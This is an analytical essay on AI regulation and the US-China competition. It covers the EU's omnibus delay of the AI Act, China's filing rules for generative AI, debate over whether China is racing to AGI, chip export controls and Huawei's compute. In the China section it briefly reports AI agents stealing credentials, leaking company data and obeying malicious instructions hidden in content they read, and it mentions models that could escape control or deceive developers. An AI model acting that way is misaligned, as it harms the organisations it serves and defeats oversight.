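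In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main duties. A Commission spokesman ruled it out. Euronews reported that on September 16 Draghi joined the calls for a pause (Kroet and Genovese, 2025). He had few complaints about the parts of the Act already in force but wanted to halt the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks". On November 19, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

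### What the omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Parliament passed it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on June 29. It entered into force on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

| Subject | Before | After the omnibus |
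|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law, with matching requirements by August 2, 2028 |
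| Simplified quality management | Firms with fewer than 10 staff | All firms with fewer than 250 staff |
| "Nudifier" apps | No explicit ban | Ban from December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2, 2025 | Still in force |

The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for those built into products, but it can last longer for an individual system. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting those requirements. Developers who update their software often will probably lose this protection sooner.

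The omnibus extends several other concessions for small companies to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. The omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance won't count as one unless its failure would endanger people or property.

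The ban on nudifiers makes the Act stricter. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their consent. A developer may not sell a system intended for this, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks adequate safeguards. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* traces the ban to a scandal over xAI's chatbot, Grok. xAI is fighting a similar law in Minnesota. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* now lists nine prohibited practices instead of eight.

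General-purpose models matter most for a race at the frontier, and the omnibus barely changed their developers' duties. Developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risks, they must also test for those risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risks in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's AI Office could begin enforcing these duties in August 2026. The omnibus also gave the office oversight of most applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

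The EU therefore delayed rules on particular uses of AI and kept its rules for frontier developers. This makes little sense as a way to compete in a race to build AGI, but more sense as a way to compete for customers. Draghi said that European firms hold more than half of the world market in industrial automation, while only about 10% of manufacturers used AI. If Europe's best chance is to put AI into machines, a rule on AI in machines could hold it back more than a rule on training models. The Act never covered AI systems used only for military purposes.

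### Missing standards and the wish to compete

The official reason for the delay is that companies couldn't yet find out exactly how to comply. The high-risk rules include requirements for accuracy, good data and human oversight, but the details are left to technical standards. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted, regulators presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without such a standard, the company has to interpret the law itself and may have to redo the work later.

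The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and then a second one in August. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others were still under development. Member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The omnibus gives both delays as reasons for changing the dates, and warns that keeping the original dates would have risked increasing costs significantly.

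The Commission's first draft suggests that this reason was sincere. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) explains that the rules for high-risk AI would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards were in place. If the Commission had only wanted companies to go faster, it would have had little reason to tie the date to standards. In March 2026, Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a position that set fixed dates instead (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the rules would then apply even if the standards were late again.

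Competition was still part of the reason for the delay. When the Council adopted the law, Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The two members who steered the law through Parliament disagreed about its purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* quotes Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, saying that "we are pressing the pause button" so that Europe can become an "AI continent". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said that the law was about legal certainty and preserved the AI Act's structure.

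Missing standards explain why the dates had to move, but not the concessions to companies with 700 employees. They also don't fully explain the timing, because the standards bodies had already missed their first deadline when the Commission ruled out a pause in July 2025. Pressure from business probably helped change the Commission's mind. But even without foreign competitors, the EU would have had good reason to postpone the rules, because the standards for complying with them weren't ready.

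### The cost of a high-risk system

The usual estimate of compliance costs comes from a 2021 study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*. They split the draft law's requirements into tasks, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied them by typical wages. For one high-risk system, they arrived at €29,277 a year:

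- €10,733 for accuracy and robustness
- €7,764 for human oversight
- €4,390 for documents and records
- €3,627 for information to users
- €2,763 for checks on training data

That is 17% of the assumed €170,000 cost of developing an average system. But the figure is for a company that would otherwise do none of this work, and many companies test their software and keep records anyway. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission put the cost to a supplier at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission a higher estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems.

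Fixed costs give more support to Draghi's worry about small companies. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. Even the lower figure is more than a start-up with a single product would have spent developing it, but for a company with 100 products it is less than €2,000 per product. The omnibus extends simplified quality management to all small and medium-sized companies, which addresses the part of the burden that falls on them most unequally.

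All these figures are forecasts made before the law was final, and they measure money, whereas the drag premise is about time. The total savings are also modest compared with the investment Europe needs. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) promises up to €5 billion in lower administrative costs by 2029, from a package that also changes rules on data and cybersecurity. Draghi cites an estimate that Europe needs almost €1,200 billion of investment every year.

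The evidence of lost time is clearer for consumer product launches. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT offline for about four weeks in 2023. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones, blaming EU competition law. Such delays may slow adoption in Europe, but they don't stop an American company from training its next model. They also come from privacy and competition law, which the AI omnibus leaves largely unchanged.

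### What privacy and labour law can tell us

The high-risk rules don't apply yet, so nobody can measure their effect. The best substitute is research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Draghi said it had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones. He named no study, but the figure matches *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, who used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than comparable American firms. Demirer and colleagues estimated the 20% by modelling how much more expensive data would have to become to cause that change, rather than by looking at companies' bills.

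Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave and that the number of new apps per quarter fell by half. They used a model of the market to estimate that in the long run the law reduces the benefit users get from apps by about a third. They reasoned that developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so a drop in new apps also reduces the number of successful ones.

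Most of the apps that disappeared had attracted few users, so the loss of a third of apps is less dramatic than it sounds. The estimate of long-run harm depends on apps that nobody built. A comparison group is also hard to find, because developers sell the same apps worldwide. Some of the apps may have left because they relied on collecting data in ways the law was meant to stop. Janssen and colleagues estimated the costs of the GDPR without putting a value on privacy.

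*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared investment in EU and American technology start-ups from July 2017 to September 2018. After the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. New companies were affected most. But the data cover only about four months under the law, and some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it. A boom in American investment for unrelated reasons would also have widened the gap.

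These studies are the strongest evidence for the drag premise, and some of their findings apply to AI. Developers need large amounts of data, and Draghi complained that legal uncertainty about using public web data causes costly delays. Like the GDPR, the high-risk rules burden small companies with paperwork, but they cover far fewer products. Counts of apps or deals also reveal little about how quickly a few large companies improve their models. The findings are more relevant to a separate EU proposal on data protection, which Parliament was still considering when it approved the AI omnibus.

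Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied a different sort of rule in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). Many French labour regulations begin when a company reaches 50 employees. The share of companies that file patents drops sharply just below that size, and companies there increase innovation less than others when demand for their products grows. A company with 48 employees has less reason to invent something if success would push it over the threshold. Aghion and his colleagues fitted a model to these data and estimated that the regulations reduce innovation in the whole economy by 5 to 6%. Almost all the loss was in incremental inventions, with little effect on radical ones.

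The finding about radical inventions may reassure those who worry about breakthroughs, but the most useful lesson for the AI Act is that exemptions that end at a certain size can discourage companies from growing. That is the problem Draghi most wanted to solve. The omnibus raises some of the AI Act's thresholds from 250 employees to 750, which helps companies that are outgrowing the lower limit but gives those near the higher one a reason not to grow past it. This deterrent should be weaker than in France, because the AI Act's costs depend on what a company sells as well as on its size.

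### Bradford's explanation

Anu Bradford, the law professor whom Abiri cites on Europe's lag, thinks critics blame the wrong laws for it. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she points out that American companies dominated the internet long before the EU passed most of its digital rules. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already huge when the GDPR took effect, and they have continued to prosper in Europe.

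Her own explanation starts with capital. The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States, according to the Commission's report. Bankruptcy is harsher in much of Europe, so a founder risks more by trying something that will probably fail. The United States has also been better at attracting skilled immigrants, who have founded many of its most successful technology companies. Strict labour laws may add to the problem, because a company that can't easily dismiss staff loses more when a risky project fails.

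The timing is good evidence that digital regulation didn't create the gap, although the EU has had a data protection law since 1995. It is weaker evidence that such regulation does no harm now. The success of American giants under the GDPR is also what one would expect if the law mainly hurts small companies. Draghi agrees with much of Bradford's diagnosis but puts more weight on Europe's divided market. He argues that venture capital is scarce partly because companies with poor prospects of growing across Europe don't seek it. The AI Act should help with this because it gives 27 countries one law, and American companies want a single national law from Congress for the same reason.

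Bradford's argument isn't a defence of regulation in general, because bankruptcy, immigration and labour rules are regulation too. The French study fits her account better than it fits the case against the AI Act, because the cost it found came from labour law. If she is right, a government worried about falling behind should change those laws first, and weakening the AI Act would do harm without doing much to close the gap.

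Some economists argue that regulation can make companies more competitive. In the 1990s, Michael Porter of Harvard Business School proposed that strict but flexible environmental rules push companies to find overlooked improvements that can more than cover the cost of compliance. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer tested part of this Porter hypothesis on American manufacturers. Industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but Jaffe and Palmer found little evidence that these industries obtained more patents.

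The mechanism behind the Porter hypothesis might work for AI. A company that has to test its hiring software may discover faults that would have lost it customers. But documenting a dataset doesn't obviously save anything, whereas a factory that reduces pollution often saves fuel or materials. The hypothesis is a reason to think that some compliance spending isn't wasted, but it doesn't show that the high-risk rules will pay for themselves.

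### Who wanted more, and who wanted less

Some in industry wanted to rewrite the rules, not just postpone them. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, declined to sign the companies' letter of July 2025 because he thought its demands didn't go far enough. He and Christian Klein, the head of the software company SAP, wanted a fundamental revision of the EU's rules on AI and data. Their complaint is at least consistent with the GDPR research, which finds that data law imposes real costs.

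In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions condemned the whole digital package, including the changes to privacy law, as the largest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history. That description overstates the AI changes Parliament eventually passed, which keep the high-risk duties and add the nudifier ban. But because of the delay, people whom software rejects for a job or a loan will wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's main safeguards.

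The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, criticises the omnibus for changing too little. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that moving the dates only gives Brussels more time. Companies that agree with her have until December 2027 to seek changes to the requirements themselves.

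## China's AI rules and whether China is racing

In 2023, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described China's AI rules as some of the earliest and most detailed in the world. Since August of that year, a Chinese company has needed the regulator's approval to offer the public a chatbot, while a European company that sells hiring software has until December 2027 to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke complained in The Wire China in 2025 that American policymakers are often told China has little intention of regulating AI.

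China's AI rules could hold Chinese companies back as much as Western rules might hold back their rivals, depending on what the Chinese rules require.

### What a company must do before release

China has no single AI act. Since 2022 it has brought out separate rules for one type of service after another.

The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on March 1, 2022. They cover the software that chooses what people see in news feeds, short-video apps, search results and online shops. If a service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China and carry out a security assessment. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that companies must also let users switch off personalised recommendations, and may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonable prices. In January 2023, further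 rules extended registration to deepfakes and other synthetic media.

The Interim Measures for generative AI followed on August 15, 2023. Before launching a new chatbot for the Chinese public, a company has to go through roughly these steps:

1. It gathers training data from lawful sources, respecting copyright and personal data.
2. It tests the model's answers. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", and asks for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of a set of harmless ones.
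3. It writes a security assessment and submits it through the regulator's provincial office.
4. It waits for a filing number, which it must display in the product.

Chinese law calls this "filing", but the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it a licence because a company can't launch without it. She wrote that no other country required one. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model only has to register with the local office.

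Since September 2025, separate rules have required AI-generated content to carry two labels, one that users can see and one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the metadata label.

In 2026, China introduced binding rules on AI companions, which the University of Cologne describes as the world's first national regulation devoted to human-like AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the requirements, which apply from July 15. A company must assess the safety of such a service before launch, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must verify the assessment before listing the app. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. After every two hours of conversation, they must remind users how long they have been talking.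 A separate March 2026 measure requires organisations whose AI work poses ethical risks to set up ethics committees.

### How long approval takes

Abiri blames regulators for the best-known delay, that of Baidu's ERNIE Bot. Baidu presented the chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on August 31, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. But the Interim Measures weren't final for most of that time, so Baidu was waiting for the government to write the rules as much as for permission under them. It may also have used the time to improve the product. Later models were cleared much faster, which suggests that uncertainty about the rules caused more delay than the rules themselves.

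Companies had completed filing for 1,245 generative AI services by October 31, 2026, according to the newest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table combines this count with the 2025 figures in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The first and third rows come from subtraction.

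| Period | Services filed | Apps registered that use a filed model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |
| Total | 1,245 | 955 |

A system that lets through about 50 new services a month isn't keeping Chinese companies out of the market. But the count would be the same whether each company had waited two weeks or four months. It also leaves out rejected applications and products that companies never submitted. And because it counts services, not models, it is a poor measure of how fast the best Chinese models improve.

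China's rules apply to services for the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model, test it and supply it to businesses without filing anything. The approval process delays public launches but mostly leaves research alone, although companies do have to spend money on cleaning data and teaching models what not to say. The rules therefore hinder Chinese companies much more in the race for customers than in the race to AGI.

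Even in the race for customers, Chinese regulation both helps and hinders Chinese companies. Zhang recounts that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and that Apple later removed over a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Waiting several weeks does Baidu little harm in China if its strongest foreign competitor can't enter the market.

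China's rule for public chatbots makes developers wait before release, which California's SB 53 never does. China's rule is stricter in that respect, but the two systems have such different purposes that China isn't a good example for someone who wants strict rules in California.

### The draft of April 2023 and the text of July

The Cyberspace Administration published a first draft of the generative AI rules on April 11, 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The final text, published in July, was much milder. The table follows Zhang's comparison, except for the information on the draft's blanket licensing, which comes from Abiri.

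| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and business use | No explicit exemption | Exempt unless the public can use the service |
| Approval before launch | All services for the public | Services that can influence public opinion |
| Accuracy | Company must ensure that output is true | Company must take appropriate measures |
| Illegal output | Company must retrain the model within three months | No deadline |
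| Profiling of users | Banned | No specific ban |
| Users who break the rules | Company must suspend or end their service | Company may warn them or limit functions |
| "Core socialist values" | Required | Required |
| Issued by | Cyberspace Administration | Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies |

Abiri counts only two substantive concessions, on blanket licensing and accuracy. Zhang's longer list is more convincing, and the research exemption on it probably matters most in a technological race. The narrower approval requirement made less difference to the big companies than it might appear, because a general chatbot open to millions of people can influence public opinion, so it still needed approval.

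Foreign competition isn't needed to explain some of the softening. No language model can guarantee that everything it writes is true, so a strict reading of the draft would have outlawed the technology. The regulator had more choice about the three-month deadline, and dropped it to spare companies the expense of retraining large models.

Zhang thinks the leniency was strategic. In her account, Chinese law works partly as a signal. Courts and agencies answer to the Party leadership and have wide discretion, so they read a new law for clues about how strict the leadership wants them to be, and investors look for the same clues. In 2023 investors needed reassurance, because a crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had wiped more than $1 trillion off their market value. The mild final text signaled to courts, agencies and investors that the officials who wanted growth had prevailed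 over those who wanted control.

The list of signatories supports her reading. The internet regulator issued the April draft alone, but the bodies that joined it in July included the ministries for industry and for science. The July version also added a law promoting scientific progress to the measures' legal basis. A Chinese legal scholar quoted by Zhang explained the result by writing that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security".

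Competition with the United States is only one of the reasons she gives for the leniency. The Chinese government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so harsh regulation would hurt its own interests. The economy was also in a slump, and AI's harms had not yet threatened political stability. American limits on chip exports then intensified the rivalry and, in her view, made Beijing even less willing to impose strict rules.

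If she is right about the chips, an American attempt to get ahead helped to weaken Chinese safeguards, which is how a race to the bottom would begin. But she infers this from the politics of the time, and the slump alone might have softened the draft. She writes that leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage, but at the risk that regulation will lag behind the technology until there is a serious accident. And because the measures are "interim", investors can't be sure that the leniency will last.

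China narrowed its rules on AI companions in a similar way. The December 2025 draft also covered customer service bots and productivity tools, which the final version leaves out, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance*. The government again spared the uses that matter most for business. But it still passed binding rules during an intense rivalry with the United States, so Chinese leaders evidently don't believe that every AI rule will make them lose the race.

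### The general AI law that has not arrived

China has also been slow to pass a general AI law. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Its 2025 plan omitted it and referred only to advancing legislation for AI's "healthy development", though Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke still described the drafting as under way that year. An April 2026 overview by 解 and colleagues covers ministerial rules based on older laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information.

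Chinese scholars have written a Model Artificial Intelligence Law. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2025) discusses it alongside self-driving cars and AI in finance, two fields regulated piecemeal rather than through a general statute. In both, officials began with local pilot projects and turned the results into national standards.

Beijing may have shelved the AI law because ministries can rewrite their own rules within months, whereas a national law would tie them down while the technology is changing. That is a simpler explanation than a decision to shelve the law in order to win the race. Zhang's theory suggests a third explanation, that the government's silence is itself a signal. For about two decades the government neither allowed nor banned the offshore company structures through which Chinese technology firms raised foreign capital. When legislators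 dropped a proposed restriction from the final investment law in 2019, investors took that as permission to carry on. AI companies might interpret the lack of an AI law in the same way, although nobody in Beijing has said that they should.

### Political control and frontier safety

The concessions of July 2023 did not extend to politics. Companies still had to make their models uphold core socialist values, which led to a joke in the industry that machines must learn how not to speak as well as how to speak.

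Zhang thinks fear of losing control over public debate has been the main driver of Chinese AI regulation from the start. In 2018 the authorities had the news app Toutiao temporarily removed from app stores over content its algorithm had recommended, and then made its owner, ByteDance, add human oversight. The Cyberspace Administration grew out of an office in the Party's propaganda department, so it is not surprising that this regulator worries more about the content a chatbot produces than about what someone could build with its help.

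A model could pass the content tests and still help a terrorist make a biological weapon, or deceive its developers. So David Sacks was roughly right when he wrote that China would "obviously not" copy Biden's executive order, which made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. China had no equivalent duty, but its developers were still regulated. For the drag premise, only the length of a delay matters, so a month spent testing what a chatbot says about Tiananmen Square counts as much as a month spent testing whether it can design a virus.

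China has paid more attention to frontier risks since 2025, mostly through non-binding measures. In February 2025, leading Chinese scientists and policy experts launched a government-backed counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In September, the government published a voluntary safety framework that covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The Communist Party had already proposed an "AI security oversight system" in a 2024 resolution.

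The binding rules have begun to move beyond content as well. Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier regulations gave only limited guidance on ethics, AI companions and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, and that three developments in July 2026 address these gaps. Agents have stolen credentials, leaked company data and followed malicious instructions hidden in what they read, so guidance on them is closer than content rules to what Western researchers mean by AI safety. The ethics measure of March 2026 requires outside experts to review certain high-risk projects, but Latham & Watkins define these as projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health.

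SB 53 requires a developer to assess whether a frontier model could escape control or help to kill large numbers of people. Neither the ethics measure nor the companion rules, as the firm describes them, require this. A Chinese developer therefore probably has lighter binding duties on catastrophic risk than a Californian one, though its duties on political speech are far heavier.

Enforcement is also hard to compare. The highest fine for breaking the companion rules is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, compared with $1 million under SB 53. But Chinese regulators can order a company to stop offering the service, which would cost a successful company far more than either fine.

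### Whether China is racing to AGI

In the most prominent official statement on the American side, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 that the United States start a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Critics pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that China was running such a programme itself.

Statements by Chinese leaders are better evidence. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In April 2025 he called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that AI was the "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. Abiri, who collects these statements, concludes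 that Party leaders present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival.

The quotations don't fully support that conclusion. Xi clearly wants China to lead in AI and stop depending on foreign technology, but none of the passages mentions AGI or a prize that only the first country can win. The official title of the 2025 session calls for AI that is "strongly oriented toward applications", and Xi warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" in his speech there, which both sides of the dispute can quote.

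Chinese companies have been more explicit. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a first step toward superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they acknowledge an October 2025 NBC News report that such talk was spreading in China and that Americans were noticing.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that some of these actors probably believe the story and others may be exaggerating the threat. They also don't see the secrecy or technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race.

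In their essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and regard current methods as a promising step that probably won't be enough to reach it. In their view, the leadership has not made AGI a national target, and instead wants AI to raise productivity so that the economy depends less on cheap exports. The government's "AI+" initiative promotes adoption across industries, and other policies supply computing power and data to companies of all sizes. They found no sign of a large state investment in a secret AGI project.

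Graylin makes a similar argument in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition is real but questions whether the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage, and whether speeding up as much as possible is the only rational response.

This is a good case, with some weaknesses. Much of it comes from one scholar, since Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the lobbying study on which Transformer based its history of the race argument. A claim can also be true even if the people promoting it stand to gain. The investor Marc Andreessen had an obvious interest when he wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", but China might still be racing. The evidence about advisers' views is from 2025 or earlier, and people who thought AGI was far off then may have changed their minds after the progress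 of 2026.

The two sides also mean different things by "China". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke look for a state project like the Manhattan Project. By that standard the United States isn't racing either, because private companies are doing the work there. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has also repeatedly loosened its own controls on chips. If company ambitions count as racing for the United States, Alibaba's should count for China. For now, it's probably most accurate to say that some Chinese companies want to build AGI or something beyond it, while their government mainly wants them to make AI useful.

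### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence for which of the two views is right is how China uses its scarce advanced chips. A government racing to AGI would concentrate them on one or two very large training projects, while one that wanted AI in every factory and hospital would spread them among many companies and cities and use more of them to run models than to train them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a data centre that serves customers this year could train a frontier model next year.

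Chinese companies also release many of their best models as open weights, with the government's support. A state that expected the first AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to let its companies give away their progress. The racing view would be more plausible if the best laboratories stopped publishing and the government restricted what their researchers could say or where they could travel. Even then, a company might keep its weights private to make more money.

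The filing system could also be evidence of whether China is racing. If Beijing believed that a few weeks might decide the race, it would have good reason to exempt the leading laboratories from approval. As of October 2026, Beijing was still adding services to the register and announcing new duties.

Abiri concedes that China's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars have to infer intentions from speeches and successive drafts. Speeches are a poor guide, because leaders use them to motivate officials and impress other countries. Plans for adoption are more reliable, because Beijing can't bring AI into every industry without telling thousands of local officials and companies what to do, and it can't do that in secret. Public documents are therefore good evidence that China is pursuing adoption, but much weaker evidence that it isn't also secretly pursuing AGI. Intelligence agencies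 would have a better chance of finding such a project.

The answer could also change with American policy, since Rendall and colleagues warn that talk of a race may push China into one.

The no-deal premise depends on both what Beijing wants and what it can do. Beijing can already use the filing system to keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, so it could enforce a joint rule on public releases at home. It would need new powers to enforce a joint rule on training, because the Interim Measures exempt research.

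## Chip exports to China and the size of the American lead

Chinese laboratories are short of advanced chips largely because the United States restricts sales to China. Supporters of the race argument are split over these export controls, which are meant to slow China down but also deprive American companies of customers.

### From the first controls to the H200

In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring a licence for selling China the most powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with slower versions just within the limits. The administration lowered the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits.

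The Trump administration first tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20 too, which Nvidia expected to cost it $5.5 billion. By August it was letting Nvidia sell the chip again in return for 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is several times as powerful, for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department wrote this into its licensing policy in January 2026. It now decides applications case by case and caps what a company can ship to China at half of what it sells to American customers.

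Some members of Congress want to take these decisions away from the president. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. The Senate put it into its version of the 2025 defence bill, but the final bill left it out. Brian Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales much as it can block arms sales, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

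### Slow the rival or sell to it

Supporters of the controls argue that China can't replace the chips it is unable to buy. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The three million figure is hypothetical, but if the estimate is right, a single year of generous licensing would cancel two or three years of the disadvantage the controls created.

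Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, argues for selling chips to China. He warns that without American chips, Chinese companies will buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and Huawei will use the money and experience to catch up. Sales also pay for Nvidia's research. Liao supports the warning in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, arguing that Huawei may not need chips as powerful as Nvidia's if it can link many weaker ones into one fast system.

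Another argument for selling chips to China concerns software. The software tools for Chinese chips are unstable and poorly documented, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Buying H200s gives those developers a reason to put off the tedious work of making Huawei's software usable.

Selling chips to China to keep its developers dependent on American suppliers also helps those developers train better models now. Dependence gives the United States leverage only if it might cut off the supply, and the Chinese government knows this. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's biggest technology companies to stop buying one of the chips Nvidia made for them. China's government wants its own chip industry so badly that Nvidia's willingness to sell probably won't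 keep the country dependent.

The claim about research money looks weak too. According to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second quarter of 2025, and its H20 sales fell by $4 billion. Its revenue from data centre computing was still $33.8 billion, 50% more than a year earlier. The same article reports a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions. If that were true, the controls would be achieving little, and selling chips to China would do little to make it dependent on American technology. But Huawei sells competing chips, so it has an interest in making the claim.

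The four premises of the race argument don't settle whether the United States should sell China H200 chips. That depends on how soon Huawei's chips will be good enough, which none of the premises addresses. The administration also had reasons for allowing the sales that were unrelated to the race, including its share of the revenue and a trade dispute with Beijing. The race argument therefore seems to guide policy quite loosely. The administration warned states that their AI laws could make America lose the race, but it also agreed to the sale of chips that China badly needs. If the Council on Foreign Relations is right, those sales could shorten the American lead by far more than any state law now in force.

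### How much computing power China has

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI in four steps:

1. They counted the cooling units in satellite images. Four buildings had enough of them for dense AI servers, with a combined capacity of about 286 megawatts.
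2. They looked for signs of activity, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and fans that had moved between exposures, and concluded that three of the four buildings were running.
3. They used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside: about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. They converted these into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. One 910C counts as about 0.76.

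The Huawei Horinger site has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of that range. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

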